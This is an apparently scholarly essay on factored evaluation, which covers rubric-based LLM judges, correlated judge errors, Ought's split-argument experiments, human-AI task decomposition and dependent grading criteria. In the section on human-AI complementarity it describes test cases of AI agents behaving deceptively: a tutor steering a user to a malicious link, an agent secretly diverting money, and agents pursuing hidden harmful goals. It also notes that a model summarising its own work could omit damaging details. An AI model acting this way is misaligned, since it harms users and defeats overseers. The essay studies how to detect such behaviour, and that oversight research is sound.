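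Asking the questions in separate calls did not make the LLM judges' verdicts more accurate. Over 27 comparisons with a decision model called Jev, the judges were significantly more accurate in four with separate calls and in three with a single call, and significantly less accurate in four either way. Against the other model, Perplexity's Decider, they did better in five with separate calls and in six with a single call, and worse in eight either way. These counts could hide a gain of a point or two, though a large gain would probably show. The two sets of runs also took place eight days apart.

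Some of the human labels in this comparison are also a poor guide to the separate criteria. In HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies marked by people, marks for correctness correlate at .94 with marks for overall helpfulness. A judge with less halo would keep the two apart, which could lower its measured accuracy. Giving every reply the same marks without reading it would have been right 60% of the time, more often than any of the three LLM judges with separate calls. On LFQA, a set of long answers to everyday questions, predicting the labels only from whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote each answer was about as accurate as judging the answers.

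### The same mistakes from different judges

Giving the questions to several different models may not catch one model's errors, because the others can make the same ones. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident from each of seven sets of texts, 84 in total, and checked what the three LLM judges had answered. Of the judges' 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

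Judges that all mark harshly would agree on some wrong answers even if they shared no deeper mistake. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often each LLM judge gave that same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. If the errors were otherwise independent, about 50% of the verdicts would have repeated Jev's. Asking all the questions in one call made almost no difference, and 96.8% of the verdicts still repeated Jev's.

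Taking the middle answer of the three LLM judges would have corrected only one of the 84 errors. Pooling the judges' answers did not produce a significantly more accurate verdict than the best single judge on any set of texts. Extra judges add little when they make the same errors, just as averaging sub-questions can't remove the errors they share.

Many of these errors are debatable. Where several people had marked each text, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items those people disagreed about. The judges may also all read the rubric in a way that differs from how the raters read it, since the raters had their own instructions. The errors may not all come from a shared gap in knowledge, but whatever the cause, another model would not have exposed them.

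### Tasks that suit splitting

Splitting a verdict into separate questions seems to work well when the verdict follows from a stated rule. In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026), eleven models made decisions such as whether evidence was hearsay and whether patients were eligible for a clinical trial. The method divided each decision into conditions and used logical rules to reach the verdict. It averaged 79.8% on F1, a score that falls with both false alarms and missed cases, compared with 75.2% when the models were shown worked examples and 74.1% when they reasoned step by step. The gain over worked examples was 2.8 points for hearsay and 3.6 for trial eligibility.

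The method failed at classifying respiratory infections from symptoms, because patients with the same symptoms can have different illnesses. The swollen calf is hard to judge for the same reason. The answers to "Is the calf swollen?", "Is it sore?" and "Has he just taken a long flight?" are all yes whether he has a strain or a clot, so a doctor has to weigh how likely each cause is and how bad it would be to miss it. It is much easier to write a rule for checking whether the reply tells him to see a doctor today.

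Splitting a question can also stop a judge from taking a shortcut. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a GPT model that labelled TikTok comments for hate speech. When asked a single question, the model tended to label a comment hostile whenever it used immigration-related words in a negative tone. Asking two separate questions made it distinguish complaints about policy from hostility. The share of welfare comments it labelled hostile fell from 62% to 34%, and its average agreement with human labels across topics rose from 74% to 79%. The two questions may also have defined hostility more clearly, so part of the gain could come from the wording.

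The best results in judging completeness depended on a good reference answer. When Zhang shortened the ASQA references, accuracy fell by 20 to 24 points whether or not the judge split the answer. Yu and colleagues' attorneys could write a reference for each legal question, although preparing or evaluating one example can take an expert up to an hour. Work that nobody can check as a whole usually has no such reference, so the evaluator has to work out what a complete answer would contain before a judge can look for what is missing.

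## Can people who each see one step of an argument judge the whole?

In the experiments so far, most judges answered narrow questions but still read the whole work. When the work is too long for that, the verdict has to come from judges who have each seen only a part. Ought tested this in an experiment published in January 2020. The approach did somewhat better than guessing, but the results depended heavily on how the answers were combined.

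### Claims about film reviews

Ought used reviews by the American critic Roger Ebert, each about a page long. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. The argument was a tree, with a few subclaims supporting the main claim and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert read the same review and added quotations that undermined each step, but could not explain what was wrong with it.

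The judges saw neither the review nor the other steps. Some received the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was, assuming the subclaims were true. Others received one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely that subclaim was. (In debate, the judge usually looks at the whole exchange before choosing a winner.)

At least four people judged each step. Ought took a fixed percentile of their estimates, such as the median, and passed the step if that figure was above a threshold. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

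The main data are 2,722 judgements on 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. The data include judgements on two simpler versions of each tree, one with only the main claim and one with quotations attached directly to that claim.

| What each judge saw | True claims that passed | False claims that passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
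| The main claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| One step of a tree with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The first two rows cover two extra trees. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.51.

Judges in the second row had evidence that those in the first row lacked, so the rise from 0.55 to 0.65 is a poor measure of the effect of splitting. Only the third row splits an argument among several people, who got 34 of 49 claims right, compared with 33 of 51 in the second row. Ought acknowledged that its results do not establish a real difference between the two. Some judges in the third row could also read more text than those in the second. Nobody judged a whole tree, so we can't tell from this experiment how much people lose by seeing one step at a time.

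Ought also chose the percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the data, picking the settings that passed the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the passes correct. Settings chosen this way would probably do worse on new reviews. For the trees with subclaims, three other settings gave accuracies of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55.

The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the expert considered the claim false. The setting behind the 0.69 therefore relied on the most sceptical judges. It used the 1st percentile of the estimates, which is close to the lowest, and required it to reach only 23%. One very sceptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. This catches errors that most people miss, but it also lets one careless judge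 have a claim rejected. The rule also becomes stricter as more people judge each step.

Other features of the experiment also call for caution. The same expert, an Ought employee, wrote both the claim and its tree, and was told to choose claims that suited a tree of this size. Many participants judged several steps of one tree, although Ought asked them to report when they recognised the argument and dropped those judgements. Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked whether further experiments had followed.

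### What goes missing between the steps

Ought reviewed the mistakes at one of the weaker settings, which used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Nine false claims had passed and twelve true ones had failed (one more error than the reported accuracy of 0.59 implies).

One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Someone who saw only those words could reasonably picture teenagers, but the reviewer was mocking immature adults, one of them a college graduate. In cases like this, a claim looks more than 60% likely given the quotation and less than 10% likely given the whole review. The second expert knew the claim was false but could quote only about 200 characters to rebut it, and the relevant details could be scattered across a 5,000-character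 review.

The same thing could happen with the swollen calf. A judge who sees only the paragraph recommending rest and ice has no reason to object, because the long flight is mentioned elsewhere.

Another false claim passed because of a logical leap. The claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established only that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. The reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics.

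This failure differs from the one in the high-school activists case because the judge could have noticed the gap by comparing the claim with the subclaims, without seeing the review. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed, and Ought also blamed overly complex steps in eight of the nine. So some steps were difficult even though they were short. The second expert could not help here either, because they could not point out a gap in someone else's argument by quoting the review. Ought proposed allowing rebuttals in the expert's own words but had not yet tested this.

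True claims could fail because the evidence for them was too spread out to quote. One review described a woman called Ruth who deals with an old racist at work, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The whole paragraph conveys that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence does. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the twelve cases where true claims failed. Ought expected larger trees to help because they would leave room to discuss such passages.

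Mistakes by the experts who built the trees, such as writing vague or overly specific subclaims, contributed substantially to eight of these twelve failures, so not all of the failures came from splitting.

A possible remedy for lost context is to give each judge a summary of everything else. *Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) describes such a system for paid online workers, who struggle with tasks like finding the most important scenes in a novel because they would have to read all of it first. Workers summarise small pieces, then combine the summaries in stages into a summary of the whole, which others can use when judging a single scene. For the film about the activists, one line saying they were adults would have been enough. But whoever writes the summary has to know which details will matter to which judge, and an AI system that summarises its own work could leave out the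 damaging ones.

### When every step has to pass

When every step must pass, a sound argument becomes more likely to be rejected as it gets longer, as happens with long checklists. If a judge passes each sound step with probability $p$, independently of the others, an argument with $n$ sound steps passes with probability $p^n$. For $p=0.9$, an argument with four sound steps passes 66% of the time, and one with ten passes 35%.

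Ought's trees had 4.2 steps on average, and 10 of the 24 true claims passed at the best setting. Under the same assumption of independence, each sound step would have passed about 81% of the time. People can therefore be right about four in five sound steps and still fail more than half of the true claims.

Ought hoped to eventually use trees with five levels, so that people could judge claims about whole collections of books. If every claim above the bottom level rests on three subclaims, a five-level tree has $1+3+9+27+81=121$ steps. With $p=0.9$, a sound argument of this size would pass about three times in a million. For it to pass half the time, judges would have to pass each sound step 99.4% of the time.

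Having several people judge each step can help. If three judges each independently pass a sound step 90% of the time and the majority decides, the step passes 97.2% of the time. Ten such steps all pass 75% of the time, compared with 35% with one judge per step, but this takes three times as many judgments. Adding judges helps much less when a subclaim sounds too strong or a quotation seems ambiguous, because several judges will reject the step for the same reason.

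Failures may also cluster in certain trees, since an expert who writes one unclear subclaim may well write another. If so, long arguments would avoid failure somewhat more often than $p^n$ suggests.

The rule does help against false claims, since judges need to recognise only one faulty step to reject an argument. Suppose an argument has three sound steps, which each pass 90% of the time, and one faulty step that passes 40% of the time. The whole argument passes 29% of the time ($0.4\times0.9^3$). The faulty step alone would lower the pass rate to 40%, and the further drop to 29% comes from judges wrongly rejecting sound steps. A longer tree would reject this false claim more often, but it would also reject more true ones. When Ought chose settings to keep false claims out, only 11 of the 49 claims passed.

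### Splitting a task between people and a model

Later experiments also gave people parts of a task, but an AI model split the task and answered some of the parts, and people could usually see the original question. These experiments therefore don't test whether people can judge a step in isolation, but they do show ways a split can go wrong.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of nearly nine subtasks. It answered them all, stated its confidence in each answer, and asked people to answer those on which it was less than 80% confident. It then combined everything into a final answer. The researchers tested this on 122 questions that the model was unsure about, and compared it with people who answered the same questions without help. These are the numbers of correct answers, using majority votes:

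| Questions | Number | People alone | Model alone | Split between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual look-ups | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long reading passages | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

In the researchers' results, human accuracy on these questions fell from 35.2% to 29.5% with splitting, although their introduction says it improved. The deception questions account for the whole loss. Without them, the split method produced 36 correct answers out of 105, and people alone produced 34. The other differences are also small in absolute terms, so the table is more useful for identifying where splitting might fail than for measuring how often it does.

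The factual questions were well suited to splitting because they were chains of separate look-ups, such as finding a year and then finding who took office in it. A person could search for one missing fact without understanding the rest. The improvement on reading passages is weaker evidence that people benefit from working on parts, because the model passed almost none of those subtasks to people and the result was no better than the model's score without help.

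The science questions required several technical constraints to be satisfied at once. In some cases the model was at least 90% confident in all its own sub-answers, requested no help and still reached a wrong conclusion, which the final step could not catch. The participants were not scientists, so a lack of expertise may also explain some of the failures.

The deception questions asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the question into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of these subtasks asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously,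 whereas the judges in Ought's experiment at least knew which claim they were assessing.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a revised method that addressed this problem. The model had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask related to it. It then filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit these and answer the rest, and the model could split unresolved subtasks again. The very poor scores on deception did not recur. On one set of 106 transcripts of AI agents, some of which were secretly pursuing a harmful goal, individual raters were right 68.6% of the time with this help and 56.0% without it.

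Across all 3,957 questions, the majority answer of three people was correct 64.5% of the time with the split and 62.5% without it. The difference depended on whether Gemini, the model that did the splitting, answered the question correctly on its own. When it did, people with the split were 11.5 percentage points more accurate than people without it. When it did not, they were 14.4 points less accurate (21.8% compared with 36.2%). The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned people to the two methods at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a difference in general ability would not easily explain why the group with the split did better when Gemini was right and worse when it was wrong.

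This is a serious problem, because a person who is meant to catch a model's mistakes is most useful where the model is wrong. It probably happened because people mostly reviewed the model's answers instead of giving their own. On a test of cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

One item asked which of two replies a user preferred. All three people without help answered correctly. The model then split the question into subtasks, such as which reply offered more empathetic and detailed validation, and gave answers that mostly favoured the wrong reply. All three people with this help chose that reply. The subtasks looked separate, but the same model answered them all. One subtask answer included the point that the two replies shared much of their text, but the final answer did not take this into account.

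Splitting a question can also lead people away from a correct answer that the model would have given. One factual task was to name a Danish film director, given only how many years after two other people he was born. The model's own answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was right. Three people who saw only its answers to sub-questions each started from a different name and birth year that the model had supplied, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

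In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output helped people check the same sentences. Their fact-checker split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, and reasoned about each claim before giving a verdict. On 280 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%, but people who also saw the claim-by-claim reasoning and the verdicts did not do significantly better than people working alone.

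This was again because people followed the model too closely. When they saw its reasoning and verdicts, they were right about 85% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% without help, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they improved when it was right (79.3%) and did no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

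People never saw the list of claims without the model's reasoning about them, so these results don't prove that splitting a sentence into claims is harmful. Letting people check each step might even reduce blind trust. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people followed an AI system through the steps of a complex fact-check and could verify each one. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, people relied on the AI less blindly, but possibly too little when it was right.

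Evidence also helped less when the raters were more experienced. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. On the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing its full output, including its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were without help.

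## What goes wrong when the criteria depend on one another?

The reply that mistook a blood clot for a strained muscle scored 75 out of 100 even though every judge answered correctly, because each criterion was worth a fixed number of points regardless of the answers to the others. Criteria can depend on one another in several ways, which don't all cause the same problem.

### Kinds of dependence

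Sometimes a reply deserves credit for meeting one criterion only if it also meets another. Advice based on a diagnosis, for example, helps only if the diagnosis is right. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it "false credit propagation" when a score counts a point whose precondition has failed. Penalties can have preconditions too. A medical rubric may deduct points for leaving out a statement of uncertainty, but the deduction makes sense only if the reply gives medical advice. If it gives none, the deduction is wrong even when the judge correctly reports that the statement is missing.

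Such links seem to be common. Lv and colleagues had a language model search HealthBench's 5,000 rubrics for them, and it found at least one link in 92% of the rubrics, with an average of 11 links among 11 or 12 criteria. Two people checked 180 links from HealthBench and two other tests and accepted 91.7%, though nobody checked how many the model had missed. When a judge passed a criterion but failed its precondition, a weighted sum still added or deducted about 9% of the available points on average. One such error is small, but a wrong diagnosis can cause several. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, some criteria are preconditions for the whole score, and an agent that fails any of them scores zero.

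How much one criterion is worth can also depend on how well the reply meets another. Clear writing adds a lot to a reply that warns of a clot, because the man has to understand the warning, but it does harm in the strain reply. A list of danger signs, by contrast, adds little to a reply that already sends him to hospital, but it could save his life if the reply has missed the clot. Lv and colleagues looked only for links in which failing one criterion lowers the worth of another, so including pairs like this last one would raise their count.

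Some points in an answer are useful only together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes groups of requirements that must all be met, where doing well elsewhere can't make up for missing one. For example, telling the man to measure both calves is of little use without telling him what difference should worry him.

Other criteria trade off, so improving the work on one tends to make it worse on the other. A reply that explains every possible cause of the swelling is more complete, but it is also longer and harder for a worried man to follow. A weighted sum can still be right in this case, since the weights set how much completeness makes up for a loss of brevity. It becomes a problem when that amount should depend on something else, such as where the reply puts its warning. A long explanation does little harm after a warning in the first line, but if the warning comes last, every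 extra paragraph delays it.

Several questions may also rest on the same evidence. For example, the sentence "Long flights can cause blood clots, so have the leg examined today" would earn a point on each of "Does the reply mention a clot?", "Does it explain why the flight matters?" and "Does it treat the swelling as urgent?" A judge model that misreads this sentence could get all three answers wrong. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) describes a similar problem for university teachers who mark with rubrics. After scoring several criteria, they can find that they have already covered almost everything there was to say about the work.

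Finally, some qualities belong only to the reply as a whole. Suppose a reply identifies the clot, quotes its guideline correctly, gives the right advice and is clear in every sentence, but spends three calm paragraphs on muscle strain before it gets to the clot. The man may conclude that a clot is unlikely. Judges in Ought's experiment with film reviews missed things because they saw too little of the text, but a judge here could read the whole reply, notice the problem and still have no question under which to report it.

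### When a weighted sum is right

Decision theorists have worked out when someone can rank things by adding up separate scores. The main condition is preferential independence. Take two replies that are equally clear and cite equally good evidence, but differ in their diagnosis and advice. If the better reply stays the better one whatever level of clarity and evidence the two share, then diagnosis and advice are together preferentially independent of clarity and evidence. In symbols, let $a$ and $b$ be two possible sets of marks on some of the criteria, and let $c$ be a set of marks on the rest:

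$$(a,c)\succsim(b,c)\;\Rightarrow\;(a,d)\succsim(b,d)\quad\text{for every } d$$

The sign $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as", and $d$ is any other set of marks on the remaining criteria.

With three or more criteria, a sum of separate scores can reproduce a ranking only if every subset of the criteria is preferentially independent of the rest. The usual sources for this result are Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) and Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives. The condition is demanding because a rubric with 11 criteria has 2,046 such subsets, although under suitable assumptions an evaluator does not have to check them all.

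If every subset passes, a suitable sum exists, provided that the ranking and criteria also meet some technical conditions, which Bouyssou and Pirlot set out in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*. The ranking must cover every pair of works, and if it places one work above a second and the second above a third, it must place the first above the third. At least three of the criteria must affect the ranking. The scales must be fine enough that a change on one criterion can exactly offset a change on another, and no criterion may matter infinitely more than another.

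Yes/no answers don't meet the condition about fine scales, so preferential independence, though still necessary, doesn't guarantee that a sum will work. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine options that satisfies preferential independence but that no sum can reproduce. An evaluator can still check by computer whether a sum fits a particular set of comparisons, because each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown scores.

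The calf criteria violate preferential independence. At 25 points each, the strain reply scores 75, while a reply that gets only the diagnosis right scores 25, even though the man would learn about the clot only from the second reply. Making the diagnosis worth more than half the points would correct this particular result, just as different weights would in the earlier comparison of aggregation rules.

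But no set of weights ranks every pair of replies correctly. If two replies both recognise the clot, the clearer one is better, so clarity needs a positive weight. If both call the clot a strain, the clearer one is, if anything, worse, because the man is more likely to act on it. Clarity would then need a negative weight. Even someone who thinks the two wrong replies are equally bad would need a weight of zero, which still conflicts with the positive weight needed in the first case.

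Whether this matters depends on how the evaluator will use the scores. Giving the diagnosis more than half the points is enough for choosing between a reply that recognises the clot and one that doesn't, but if the evaluator is comparing several wrong replies, the most persuasive one will still get the highest score.

Judges who score each criterion separately may not produce a correct sum, even when one exists. Suppose a reply helps only if it is right, the man understands it and he acts on it. The first reply has a 50% chance of each. The second has a 90% chance of being right, a 90% chance of being understood and a 10% chance of moving him to act. If these chances are independent, the first reply helps 12.5% of the time and the second 8.1%. Adding the chances gives the first reply 1.5 and the second 1.9, so the less useful reply scores higher.

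This example satisfies preferential independence, because multiplying the chances gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. But a judge looking at one criterion would naturally report the chance, not its logarithm. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) explains that adding separately assigned scores also requires difference independence, which means that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. The example fails this condition, because making the man more likely to act is worth more if the reply is probably right.

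Decision analysts Smith and Dyer wrote the paper after an argument in which Smith doubted that anyone needed this extra condition. They think most practitioners assume it, often without saying so. One of their examples is a study that compared 43 concepts for the US Air Force by adding up scores on 134 attributes. Factored evaluation relies on the same assumption whenever isolated judges each score one criterion and a weighted sum combines their scores.

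The fault may lie in the choice of criteria rather than in adding up the scores. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so nobody can score the wine without knowing the main course. They report that many authors blame such failures on poorly chosen criteria. One could instead score how well the wine suits the food. Similarly, an evaluator could replace "the advice follows from the diagnosis" with "the advice suits the man's condition", which the strain reply would fail. But the questions about diagnosis and advice would then both depend on whether he has a clot, so a judge who misses the clot would get both wrong.

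### When several judges vote on each criterion

Dependent criteria cause another problem when several judges answer each question and the majority decides. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with a court case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

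| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had described a narrower problem, the doctrinal paradox, in which a court reaches different verdicts depending on what its judges vote on. Mongin (2012) emphasises that the two problems are distinct.

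The defendant is liable if the judges vote separately on the contract and the breach (a premise-based procedure), but not if they vote only on liability (a conclusion-based procedure). Factored evaluation is premise-based if the judges vote on each criterion and the work must pass them all. Counting the judges' overall verdicts is conclusion-based.

The contrast can be starker with three criteria. Suppose a reply about a calf must pass on diagnosis, evidence and advice, and each of three judges fails it on a different one. Every criterion passes by two votes to one, although all three judges think the reply should fail. List and Pettit describe the same pattern among employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure.

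The two procedures could disagree often. If three judges each pass each of the three criteria 70% of the time, and all nine answers are independent, the reply passes 48% of the time when the judges vote on each criterion and 27% of the time when they vote on the overall verdict. LLM judges often make the same mistakes, so their answers would vary less and the procedures would probably disagree less often.

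A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved this for any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and its negation. They assume that each person takes a position on every claim, is consistent, and accepts whatever follows from the claims they accept. No rule for combining the judgements can then do all of the following:

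- handle every possible combination of such judgements;
- treat all the people alike;
- treat all the claims alike, so that the group's answer on a claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and in the same way for every claim;
- always give the group a set of judgements that is as complete and consistent as each person's own.

Premise-based voting does not treat all the claims alike, since the judges vote only on the premises and the conclusion is deduced from them. Conclusion-based voting leaves the group without shared reasons. In the court case, the defendant would escape liability even though most judges believe there was a contract and most believe there was a breach.

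Premise-based voting on AI work identifies which criterion failed, and it can also be more accurate. Suppose a reply meets all three criteria, and each of three judges recognises this 90% of the time on each criterion, independently. The reply passes 92% of the time if the judges vote on each criterion, but only 82% if they vote on the verdict, because two judges can wrongly fail it on different criteria. If the reply fails one criterion, voting on criteria is slightly worse, wrongly passing it 2.6% of the time compared with 1.9%.

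However, premise-based voting requires agreement about which claims are the premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. A doctor might be certain that the calf reply is dangerous and work out from that which criterion it fails.

List and Pettit's theorem covers yes/no judgements, not degrees of confidence. The dilemma disappears if the evaluator averages the judges' marks and takes a weighted sum, because the total is the same whether the evaluator combines the judges or the criteria first. However, a weighted sum can't represent a precondition, so good advice can make up for a wrong diagnosis. An all-must-pass rule prevents this, but it can produce the dilemma when judges vote.

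### The case for judging the whole

A holistic judge doesn't need a formula for any of these dependencies. Sadler argues that universities should therefore reconsider using holistic grading for essays and other open-ended work. A typical rubric with six criteria makes no allowance for the 15 pairs that might interact, or for the more than 40 larger combinations, but an experienced marker could in principle take account of them all. Adding up points also rewards polish in work that fails at its main task. In Sadler's example, a student barely addresses the task, and credit for good presentation would mislead them. The strain reply's 25 points for clarity are a similar case.

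Sadler also doubts that a preset list of criteria can cover everything that matters. Essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from published lists and could have added others. He suggests testing a list by looking for outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, and for work that does well on every criterion but isn't good. If either exists, the list is missing something. The reply that leaves its warning until the fourth paragraph shows that the four calf criteria fail this test.

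Teachers notice such mismatches when an essay they think brilliant gets a middling total. Some then change the marks on the criteria until the total agrees with their overall impression. Later readers will take those marks for separate judgements, though they all come from that overall impression.

Sadler bases these observations on conversations with university teachers and doesn't measure how often they occur. He also acknowledges that traditional holistic grading has serious weaknesses. Markers get tired, and they let the previous essay and what they know of a student's personality influence their grades. His claim that holistic grading gives a "truer" result is about what it could achieve if done properly. He excludes technical work whose quality depends entirely on measurable criteria, such as whether a method is correct, efficient and robust.

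Another argument against fixed lists is that people revise their criteria while grading. Shankar (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this with EvalGen, a tool that helps people generate criteria for a language model's outputs and automatic checks for applying them. Users grade some of the outputs themselves, and EvalGen chooses the checks that best match their grades. The users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them decide what their criteria were. Shankar calls this "criteria drift", and adds that some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs the users had seen.

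Someone writing criteria for the calf reply might not think to ask where the warning should come until a reply puts it last. In factored evaluation, if the evaluator fixes the questions in advance and gives each judge only one, no judge is responsible for noticing what the list leaves out. But an evaluator who adds a question halfway through has to regrade the earlier replies to hold them all to the same standard.

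### Holistic verdicts and unstated rules

Holistic judgement still has to combine the criteria. A doctor who gives the strain reply 2 out of 10 has weighed the wrong diagnosis against the clear writing, but may not be able to say how. Sadler accepts that markers may not know their own rule and may use different rules at different grade levels. If the doctor then gives 6 to another reply that misses a clot, nobody can tell whether the score reflects a subtle interaction between the criteria or whether the doctor just liked the prose.

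Writing the rule into an LLM judge's instructions doesn't fully solve this, because we can't see how the judge applies it. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, warn that the model may leave out a check, apply the steps in the wrong order or enforce a limit inconsistently. Suppose the instructions say that a reply that misses an emergency can score at most 2. If the judge gives such a reply a 4, we can't tell from the score alone whether the judge didn't apply the limit or didn't detect the emergency.

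An unstated rule can be better than a stated one. A weighted sum predicted the reviewers' ratings poorly in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, probably because the reviewers were responding to something a sum can't express. But a more complicated rule isn't necessarily more accurate. Sadler summarises research in which formulas did at least as well as experts in some settings and consistently worse in others. In some of these settings, equal or even random weights worked almost as well as fitted ones.

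Sadler thinks this research has little bearing on grading essays, because no independent fact can show which grade was right. Medical advice is easier to check because a scan can show whether the man has a clot. With enough such cases, an evaluator could find out whether doctors' overall impressions pick out dangerous replies better than a stated rule does.

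## How can an evaluation take account of dependent criteria?

One way to deal with dependent criteria is to avoid writing them. *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, requires that the score on one rubric item not depend on any other item. A judge can then answer each question without knowing the other answers, but the value of one answer can still depend on another. Clear writing, for example, does little for the man with the swollen calf if the diagnosis is wrong.

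If the criteria still depend on one another, an evaluator can account for this in the aggregation rule, show later judges the earlier answers, ask extra questions about how the criteria relate, or collect all the separate answers before anyone gives an overall verdict.

### Gates

The simplest way to account for dependent criteria is to use a gate, a criterion that must be met before others earn credit. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI systems that support caregivers, scores several dimensions from 0 to 3, but some failures make a system fail overall, whatever its other scores.

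In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images. They label each criterion essential or additional and add up the weighted marks, but a gate sets the total to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. If the diagnosis were an essential criterion, the strain reply would score 0, however clear its writing.

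However, one wrong judgement about a gate can make a good reply lose all its credit. A safety gate on ShellBench, for example, would often have rejected work wrongly, because annotators overturned many of the judge's failing verdicts on safety. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by using ordinary code where they can. A language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time, without seeing the correct value, and a program then compares the two. The models they trained averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for a correct final answer. But the two training methods differ in much more than the gate, so the gate may not be the cause of the improvement.

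### Fixing the rule before seeing the work

A rubric may need more than one gate. It might average some criteria, cap the result if the reply is unsafe, and leave out another criterion when it doesn't apply. In Graph-Structured Rubrics, the method from Chen and colleagues, a program carries out these steps, so the judge can't skip any or apply them in the wrong order.

First, a language model reads the task and the rubric, but none of the replies, and writes a graph. Some points in the graph are criteria for a judge to assess, and others are operations that convert marks, combine them, or apply a cap or veto. A program checks that the graph can run, for example that it has no loops, and sends any errors back to the model to fix. The first graph that passes becomes final.

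Next, the judge marks the reply on each criterion without receiving its marks on the others, and the program carries out the operations in order. The last step, Readout, converts the result into a score from 1 to 5 or picks the better of two replies.

In the calf example, the graph might average the four marks and cap the result at 2 if the reply misses an emergency. Suppose the strain reply gets 1 for diagnosis and 5 for everything else. Its average is 4, but the judge reports a missed emergency, so the cap lowers the score to 2. If the reply had kept its 4, the evaluator could check the judge's answer about the emergency to see whether the judge or the graph was at fault.

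Chen and colleagues compared the graph with a weighted sum of the same marks, and with a judge that gave one overall score. The table shows how often each method matched the reference score exactly, averaged over six runs with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

| Test | One overall score | Weighted sum | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGGen | 41.0% | 41.9% | 44.5% |
| UltraFeedback (TruthfulQA questions) | 43.0% | 44.3% | 50.1% |
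| HelpSteer2 | 35.8% | 40.5% | 43.8% |
| SummEval, relevance only | 24.1% | 33.0% | 33.3% |

The graph won on all four tests, but it may not have been much better at telling good replies from bad ones. Its scores correlated with the reference scores about as well as the weighted sum's did, though slightly less well on HelpSteer2 and SummEval. The weighted sum was also within one point of the reference more often on BiGGen and HelpSteer2. Some of the graph's gain may come from better rounding, since it includes its own rule for converting results into whole numbers.

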